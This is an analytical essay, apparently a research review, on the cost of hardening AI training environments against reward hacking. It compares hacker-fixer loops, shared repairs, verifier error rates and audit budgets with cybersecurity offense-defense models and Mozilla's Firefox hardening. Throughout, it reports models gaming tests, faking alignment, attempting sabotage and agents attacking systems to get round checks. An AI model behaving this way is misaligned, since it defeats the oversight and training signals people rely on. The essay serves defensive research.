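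Human review costs far more. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $84 per task, more than 50 times the recorded cost of the loop. The comparison is not exact, because the engineers were also fixing tests that rejected valid work. Neither method removed all the exploits, as Rajan's later attacks on the repaired SWE-bench Pro showed.

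### When many environments share a repair

A repair becomes cheaper per environment if many environments can use it. Let F be the cost of finding the repair, n the number of environments that need it, and a the cost of adapting and testing it in each one. The cost per environment is then

F/n + a.

Sharing reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* measured the cost with and without sharing. When the system repaired each task separately, 82 repairs covered 81 of the 256 repositories and took 0.86 GPU-hours. With sharing, 11 direct repairs spread to all 256 repositories in 0.49 GPU-hours. The average cost fell from about 38 to 7 GPU-seconds per repaired repository. (These figures presumably leave out the detectors, which had to run suspicious programs again.)

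In that run, the system had labels showing which of the eight families each task belonged to. A laboratory with a large, untidy collection may not have such labels, so the Tencent team also tried a version that looked for similar tasks by comparing file permissions and test structure. In that version, seven direct repairs led to 217 transfers, and the policy's Pass@8 on new tasks was almost the same, at 45.8 percent compared with 46.7 percent with labels.

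The shared repository for KernelBench saved work in a similar way, though less clearly. The final verifier for the matrix-multiplication task retained 15 of the 171 contributed patches. If each of the 100 tasks had needed 15 patches of its own, the fixers would have had to write 1,500 instead of 171. But the small number retained suggests that much of their work was redundant, or that later patches replaced it.

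Sharing defences doesn't work when environments have little in common. Zhong and colleagues point out that their shared defences are tied to the infrastructure they protect and don't carry over to unrelated formats. For example, a protected timer is useless in an untimed task.

For the same reason, specification gaps take a lot of work to fix, since each needs its own test. In the Tencent experiments, 11 direct repairs were enough for 256 tasks with structural flaws, while the 32 tasks with incomplete tests received 88 additions during training.

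A mistake in a shared patch, like the one in the KernelBench patch that broke load_inline, also spreads to every environment that uses the patch. Builders who reduce a, the cost of testing each transfer with valid solutions, may therefore introduce the same false rejection into all of them.

### Compared with buying and training on a task

Hardening seems cheap next to the price of environments. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on them. At an assumed price of $1,000 per task, that would buy a million tasks, and hardening them all at SETA's rate would cost $1.65 million, or 0.17 percent of the purchase. At an assumed price of $50 per task, hardening would add 3.3 percent.

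The hacker-fixer loop can cost about as much per task as the compute for a small training run. Each main run in the Tencent study took 108 to 196 GPU-hours for 256 tasks, or 25 to 46 minutes of GPU time per task. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is $1.27 to $2.30 per task.

The policy in those runs had only 4 billion parameters and wrote a single response per attempt. Training a much larger model on tasks that take hours costs far more, but hardening those tasks also costs more, because the attacker and the solver have to work through them too. The relative cost then depends largely on the number of attempts. Training made about 160 attempts at each task, while a round of the loop needs at most three attacks plus a few repairs and fresh solves. Several training runs can also use the same hardened environment, which spreads the cost of hardening it.

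Delay may cost a lab more than model calls do. Estimates based on the price of model calls leave out delays like Anthropic's month-long freeze.

### Errors that training can tolerate

Some verifier errors aren't worth fixing. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage from errors depends more on whether the policy can learn to cause them than on how often they occur.

Random verifier errors mostly slow learning down. In Cai and colleagues' model, the learning signal is proportional to J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, where ρ₀ is the rate of false passes and ρ₁ the rate of false rejections. The policy should learn nothing when J is zero. When J is negative, failed attempts receive higher rewards than correct ones, so training makes the policy worse. In one experiment that the survey cites, the verifier's rewards were reversed on 40 percent of the questions, which gives J = 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model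 still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent when the rewards were correct.

The formula isn't a reliable guide for every model. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30 percent of questions had reversed rewards, although J was 0.4. The mix of errors also matters. In a code generation experiment with J = 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors.

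Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. On arithmetic tasks, researchers made the verifier pass any answer that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for normal training. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the policy never learned to use it. The loss of accuracy depended on how much reward the trigger added and how often the policy produced it before training.

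Some verifier errors follow a pattern but give the policy nothing to exploit. For example, incomplete tests for a set of simple Python problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on new problems. The share of false passes didn't grow over 800 updates, presumably because the wrong programs that passed had no common feature that training could reinforce.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, by Moya, Thornley and Lin, describes when an exploitable error starts to reduce correct work. Let p be the share of all attempts that pass, and q the share of passes that are exploits. The share of attempts that are correct is then p(1 − q). Suppose that p rises from 50 to 60 percent during training while q rises from 10 to 30 percent. The reward has gone up, but correct attempts have fallen from 45 to 42 percent. In general, this happens when

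p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

Two factors determine whether q grows. The first is proportional to q, because exploits contribute more to each update when they make up more of the passes. The second depends on how similar exploits are to correct work. If the changes that make correct answers more likely than failures also make exploits more likely than correct answers, exploitation grows faster. The opposite effect can stop the growth. An error rate that starts out harmless can therefore become harmful even if the verifier doesn't change.

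So the error rate that training can tolerate varies, and the attack success rates on the cost curve don't measure how much harm the remaining exploits would do in training.

The evidence for these differences comes from a narrow range of experiments. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Where to spend a limited number of strong checks

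Studying the rewards more closely would cost almost nothing, but Moya, Thornley and Lin prove that it can't reveal exploits in general. Two cases can have the same verifier and the same policy, yet every answer that passes is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Both produce the same prompts, answers and rewards, so no analysis of that record alone can tell them apart.

Some information has to come from a source outside the verifier, such as a fuller test suite, a second model or a person. Even the detectors in the Tencent study depended on outside information, because their designers had decided in advance what suspicious code looks like.

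If such a check takes too many resources to run on every pass, it matters a lot which passes are checked. Li and colleagues start with the groups where the fewest attempts pass. If the passes in a group are either all exploits or all correct, and both cases are equally likely whatever the number of passes, the value of one check is proportional to the advantage that GRPO gives each pass. In a group of 16, checking a lone pass is then nearly four times as valuable as checking one pass out of eight. In practice, this order also found more exploits. At the start of training, 55 to 63 percent of checks caught one, compared with about 45 percent when the order was random.

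The same method failed when Li and colleagues checked too few passes. When they checked 20 percent of passes in coding tasks, exploitation ended below 0.3 percent in both runs. When they checked 10 percent, it ended at 40 and 45 percent, because too many exploits still earned rewards for the penalties to outweigh them. A much heavier penalty cut exploitation to about 2 percent at first, but the rate rose again and reached 45 percent when the team extended the run.

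A developer may be able to estimate the necessary budget in advance. Li and colleagues applied each checking method to about 1,000 prompts at the start of training and calculated whether the combined update would push the policy towards exploits or away from them. This correctly predicted the outcome of 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they recorded a prediction beforehand. The method has been tried in only two environments and itself requires strong checks, but it costs much less than a failed run.

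The method reduced the number of checks most in the second environment, a set of arithmetic puzzles, where it used 28 percent as many as a full audit. Accuracy on new problems stayed within about two points of the full audit's. Two methods that checked randomly chosen passes and enlarged the corrections to compensate also suppressed exploitation, but accuracy ended between 6 and 12 points lower. Their updates matched those of a full audit on average, but individual updates were much noisier.

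Both environments had an automatic strong check that was reliable and cheap. When the Tencent team used the method, a single run needed 12,160 checks. At five minutes each, a person would need about 1,000 hours to do them all. Human checks could therefore cover only a small sample, and the 10 percent result suggests that a sample below the threshold may achieve little. Using a model as the strong check would be cheaper, but the policy could learn to exploit its blind spots.

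Developers can also use strong checks before training to decide which tests to repair. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 16 sample solutions per task that predicted which incomplete tests would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false passes.

### The price of a missed exploit

The most immediate loss from an exploitable verifier is a wasted training run. Without a defence, training the Tencent policy took at least 108 GPU-hours and left it slightly worse at solving new tasks than when it started. The shared repairs that prevented this took 0.49 GPU-hours. The experiment made failure unusually likely, since every task was hackable and the policy had already seen examples of cheating, but the repairs would have saved as much compute as they used, on average, even if the chance of failure had been only about 0.5 percent.

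Repairing the environments after the policy had learned to cheat took between 48 and 72 GPU-hours, about a hundred times as much as the early repairs. The policy still exploited most of the unrepaired tasks.

Exploits can also carry over to later models. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions, of which 1.2 percent contained an exploit. Two of the six began exploiting within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. An exploit that a developer misses in one model may therefore also harm a successor trained on that model's output.

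The most serious effect of exploits may be that they change how the model behaves on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments from Anthropic's production runs. The model learned to exploit the environments. It also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, although the training had not directly rewarded any of this. Ordinary safety training restored good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted when the model worked as an agent.

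In that study, the researchers also found a simple way to limit the damage. When the training prompt presented exploiting the environment as acceptable, the model still learned to exploit it, but the wider misalignment disappeared. They suggest that the model otherwise associates cheating with bad conduct in general. If this remedy works reliably, a missed exploit does much less harm, though it still wastes training by rewarding work the model hasn't really done.

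The difference in cost is clear in Anthropic's experiment of August 2026, in which a model trained on 80 hackable environments went on to attack outside systems in simulations. At SETA's rate, running the hacker-fixer loop on 80 environments would cost about $132 in model calls. Production environments are probably more expensive to harden than SETA tasks, and the loop would have missed some of the flaws. A laboratory would also have to harden the rest of its collection, because it doesn't know in advance which environments are hackable. If the 80 were a tenth of the total, hardening them all would cost $1,320. The price of model calls is therefore unlikely to be what limits hardening, and at Anthropic in early 2026 the bottleneck was human review.

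## How exploitation in training differs from computer security

Words such as "exploit", "patch" and "attacker" come from computer security, where people have long argued over whether attack or defence is easier. Scholars of war ask the same question and call the answer the *offense-defense balance*. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define it for ground wars as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

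Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go around it, but doubling the spending may extend the wall along the whole border. They find a similar pattern in a simple model of software flaws.

### When more searching helps the defender

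Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and fixes D. If each side's finds are random and independent of the other's, the average number of flaws the attacker can still use is

A × (N − D)/N.

If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10, the attacker is left with an average of 9 that the defender hasn't fixed. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds all 100. More searching mostly helps the attacker while the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but eventually the defender has fixed nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that better tools for finding flaws could favour attackers at first and defenders later.

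The model makes three assumptions that are not quite true of training environments: that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other finds, that searching keeps turning up flaws at the same rate, and that nobody adds new flaws.

A policy and an auditing model probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the builder. Suppose an environment has 100 flaws, and the builder has fixed the 80 that the auditor found. If the policy can find 50 of the 100, and the two models search independently, about 10 of those 50 will be unfixed. If both models find flaws in the same order, from easiest to hardest, all 50 will already be fixed. But a policy that can find 90 in that order will still have 10 to exploit.

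Searching also turns up fewer new flaws over time, as it did in the later rounds of the hacker-fixer loop. Suppose each unit of effort finds one of the 100 flaws at random, including flaws the searcher has already found. After 100 units on each side, the attacker has about 23 usable flaws instead of none, and it takes about 460 units each to reduce that to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns don't change the basic pattern. This holds here, but the defender needs far more effort before the pattern helps.

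The assumption that nobody adds flaws is the least realistic, because laboratories keep adding environments. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of missile defence may be a better comparison. Each incoming missile has some chance of getting past the interceptors, so if both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through. Similarly, if each environment gets two independent audits that each catch 80 percent of flaws, 4 percent escape, which is 40 out of 1,000 or 400 out of 10,000. Spending ten times as much to audit ten times as many environments keeps that share from rising, but the builder never reaches the point where every flaw is caught. Repairs that protect many environments at once can lower the share.

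Finally, both models assume that a defender who knows about a flaw can fix it. But a narrow patch may not fix the flaw, and no change to the verifier's code can fix it if honest and fake work leave identical evidence.

### What favours the builder

In training, one laboratory decides both how hard to search for flaws and how many attempts the policy gets, whereas in a war each side decides its own spending. The laboratory can postpone training until an audit is finished, or take away a tool the task doesn't need. It can also make honest work a better way to earn reward by removing impossible tasks, while a browser maker has little influence over what criminals could earn honestly.

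The laboratory can also record everything the policy does. An intruder tries to leave no trace and may save a valuable exploit for one important target, whereas a policy repeats a successful exploit across many rollouts. However, large runs produce far more rollouts than people can read, and the record doesn't show which passing rollouts used an exploit.

Builders also avoid a problem that has become urgent for software companies. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the fix appears in public source code before most users have installed it. Attackers can compare the old and new code, find the flaw, and use it against people who haven't updated. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3 can do this with some flaws that stronger models had found. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla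 veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that the same model compromised six versions of Firefox in a laboratory test by Epoch AI.

Mozilla now updates Firefox weekly and keeps the tests for each fix secret until the fix ships. It also plans to stagger fixes, so that a published patch reveals only one of the flaws an attacker needs. The builder of a training environment can instead replace it everywhere before the next training update, and the policy never encounters the old version again. If an exploit has already spread, the developer can restore a copy of the policy saved before it did and rerun the training, whereas a software company can't erase what attackers have learned. Rerunning the training wastes the computing power spent since that copy was saved, and the developer has to know roughly when the exploit appeared.

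A software company also has to guess which models its future attackers will use, while an AI laboratory can audit its environments with a copy of the model it is training. The audit should then find many of the same exploits that the model would find during training. This overlap shrinks as training changes the model, which is why a single audit by the model as it was at the start of training found so little in the Tencent experiments.

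### What favours the policy

Someone trying to break into a company's network risks being caught with every failed attempt. In training, the only consequence of a failed rollout is usually that the policy misses the reward, and it gets many thousands more attempts.

A policy can find exploits without intending to. These accidental finds resemble *fuzzing*, in which testers feed a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see what breaks. An ordinary attacker who stumbles on a flaw still has to recognise its value. The policy doesn't have to, because the exploit earns reward and the training update then makes it more likely to happen again.

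Browsers also have more layers of protection than training environments, where a model often needs only one flaw to get a false pass. Firefox runs each website's code in a restricted process, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over that process and another to escape from it. If each layer independently had a 10 percent chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance of getting through both would be 1 percent.

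The number of targets also differs. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort to harden one browser in early 2026. A laboratory may have thousands of environments with different tests, and it can't give each one a team that large.

Lastly, an attacker can't use an old software flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. But a model that learned to cheat in one training environment can keep cheating in others after that environment is repaired, as happened after the late repairs in the Tencent study.

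### When "attacker" is the wrong word

The auditing models in hardening experiments are attackers in the full sense because they are instructed to cheat. A policy in training has only the task's instruction and the reward. Suppose the policy is asked for a fast program to multiply matrices, and the tests use a single matrix size. If it writes a program for only that size, it may be gaming the tests, or it may be doing what a sensible engineer would do. If the builder wanted a program for all sizes, they should have specified that in the instruction.

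Treating such a case as an attack leads to the wrong repair. The instruction needs changing, but a stricter verifier would reject a reasonable reading of it. In Zeng's version of the hacker-fixer loop, the fixer isn't allowed to edit the instruction. That rule stops it from replacing the task with an easier one, but it also prevents the loop from correcting a misleading instruction.

Beren Millidge, who writes about machine learning, goes further in an August 2026 essay, arguing that "reward hacking" is a misleading name for a badly specified reward, because the policy is doing exactly what it was trained to do. He repeats another writer's comparison with Newton's method, a procedure for finding where a function equals zero. If you don't like the solution it finds, the fault is in the function you gave it.

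This explains where the behaviour comes from, but the behaviour can still be adversarial. For instance, the agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for ways around a check they believed was there. Builders need security measures against agents like these, even if a bad reward caused the behaviour.

### Courts and appeals

Millidge thinks that patching by hand will eventually fail. The effort people can put into it is limited, while the policy's ability to search grows every year and longer tasks offer more actions than anyone can anticipate. Training the verifier against the policy would match their abilities, but not their information. The policy gets a reward for every attempt, whereas the verifier depends on a limited supply of human judgments about what counts as cheating. Millidge therefore proposes procedures for handling doubtful cases:

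- The policy can appeal during a task if it thinks the task is impossible or the verifier is wrong. It has to attach evidence that others can check, for example that a required file is missing.
- After the task, the policy reports any exploits it used. It earns a separate reward for an accurate confession, an idea Millidge takes from OpenAI.
- The verifier keeps an archive of past exploits, which the policy can't read.
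- A stronger judge settles disagreements between the verifier and the confession. It also examines a random sample of the attempts in which neither reported a problem, and passes the hardest cases to people.

He remarks that this amounts to reinventing a legal system. A court also must reach decisions when any participant may be mistaken or dishonest and nobody has direct access to the truth.

To discourage exaggerated appeals, the policy states the probability p that its appeal will succeed and receives a penalty of (p − o)², where o is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance is 30 percent, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.3 and 0.70 for claiming certainty, so honesty minimizes the expected penalty. However, a policy can file a hopeless appeal, give it a probability of zero and receive no penalty. The scoring rule would need a separate penalty for wasting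 the judges' time.

A more serious difficulty is that, on an impossible task, an undetected exploit earns the full reward, while a successful appeal only resets the attempt. Millidge would add environments known to be impossible and penalise a policy that doesn't appeal in them. He would also prompt for appeals at random moments in ordinary tasks, because a policy might learn to spot the impossible environments and appeal only there.

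Two incidents support his emphasis on procedure. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had impossible tasks, and Millidge notes that they had no way to object. Anthropic's backlog of flagged environments was also an organisational problem.

But some of the largest improvements so far came from ordinary security engineering. For example, verifier separation and a protected timer stopped nearly all blind attacks on KernelBench without any appeals or judges. Millidge's procedures also depend on such protection, and he acknowledges that a policy that could edit the archive or forge the judge's messages would defeat them.

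The comparison with law is weakest on deterrence. Courts can deter people with rare but severe penalties because people hear about the penalties others receive. Training changes a policy only through the rewards and penalties for the attempts that the policy samples. When Li and colleagues checked too few passes, a much heavier penalty worked for a while and then failed. Random audits may therefore be more useful for estimating how many exploits the other checks miss than for deterring them.

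Millidge's last proposal addresses the habits that stay in a model's weights after training. Developers would discard the policy after reinforcement learning, label its rollouts with descriptions that include whether they contain exploits, and train a fresh model to produce the behaviour each label describes. Users could then ask the fresh model for honest work. This would avoid copying the policy's habits directly, but any exploit mislabelled as honest would train the fresh model to treat cheating as honest work. Millidge calls his ideas speculative and reports no experiments.

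### Are defenders gaining in ordinary software?

Mozilla provides the most detailed evidence about AI-assisted repair outside training. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox received 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws fixed that April, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. One of the bugs Mozilla described was 20 years old.

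Mozilla argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that attackers used to have the advantage because they needed only one flaw, while defenders couldn't find them all. It now believes defenders can find them all, since "the defects are finite". In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, Mozilla expects to reach the level of effort at which more searching favours the defender.

It had not clearly done so by the autumn. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Firefox 159, released in late October, contained 167 security patches. The Firefox team was spending 27 percent of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). These figures show that searching still finds flaws, but they don't measure how many remain. Epoch AI's test is more informative because its attacks on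 Firefox used a previously unknown flaw. Mozilla had missed that flaw during eight months of scanning with stronger models than the one that used it.

The same abilities also help attackers. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Cyber model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and wrote 948 working exploits for the Linux kernel (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Schneier agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly (*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, 2026).

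Smaller projects may not manage that. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) points out that Mozilla has more staff and money than many open-source projects. Maruccia's *Mozilla says Claude AI uncovered over 100 Firefox bugs* reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is among the projects that have discouraged or banned AI-generated contributions after receiving many poor ones. Even well-founded reports can cause trouble. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the flood of discovered flaws could lead to more outages if companies handle it badly. Similarly, a rushed repair to a verifier can make it reject valid work.

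### What builders can borrow

Mozilla's first experiments with language models, including GPT-4, produced too many false reports to be useful. Its current system requires the model to build a test case that triggers the suspected bug, and a standard tool then detects the memory error. Builders of training environments can check reports of tampering and leaked answers the same way, by rerunning each exploit. Specification gaps are harder to confirm, because a program that passes the tests without doing the real task doesn't crash anything, and someone still has to decide what the instruction required. Mozilla's pace of repair is therefore a poor guide to how quickly builders could close those gaps.

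Design changes carry over well from computer security to training environments. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's restricted process by altering *prototypes*, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla stopped fixing these escapes one at a time and made the templates unchangeable by default. When it later read the logs of its AI attackers, it found that the change had blocked many attempts to use this route, and none had succeeded. Builders of training environments could also read the logs of failed attacks to learn which defences are working, which they can't tell from a low success rate alone.

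Mozilla also found that once it had a system for sorting, fixing and testing reports, it could easily switch to a newer model. By late October 2026, Antipov reports, its developers were checking new code changes for flaws. A laboratory could do the equivalent by attacking every new or altered environment with the latest models before it enters training. This would reduce the number of new flaws as well as the number already there.

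Mozilla is confident that Firefox's flaws are finite because the browser is simple enough for people to understand. It warns that if AI-written code becomes too complex for people to understand, the complexity of bugs could grow as fast as the ability to find them. This warning applies at least as strongly to training environments, many of which are already generated automatically. These include the SETA tasks, where hardening worked least well against blind attacks.
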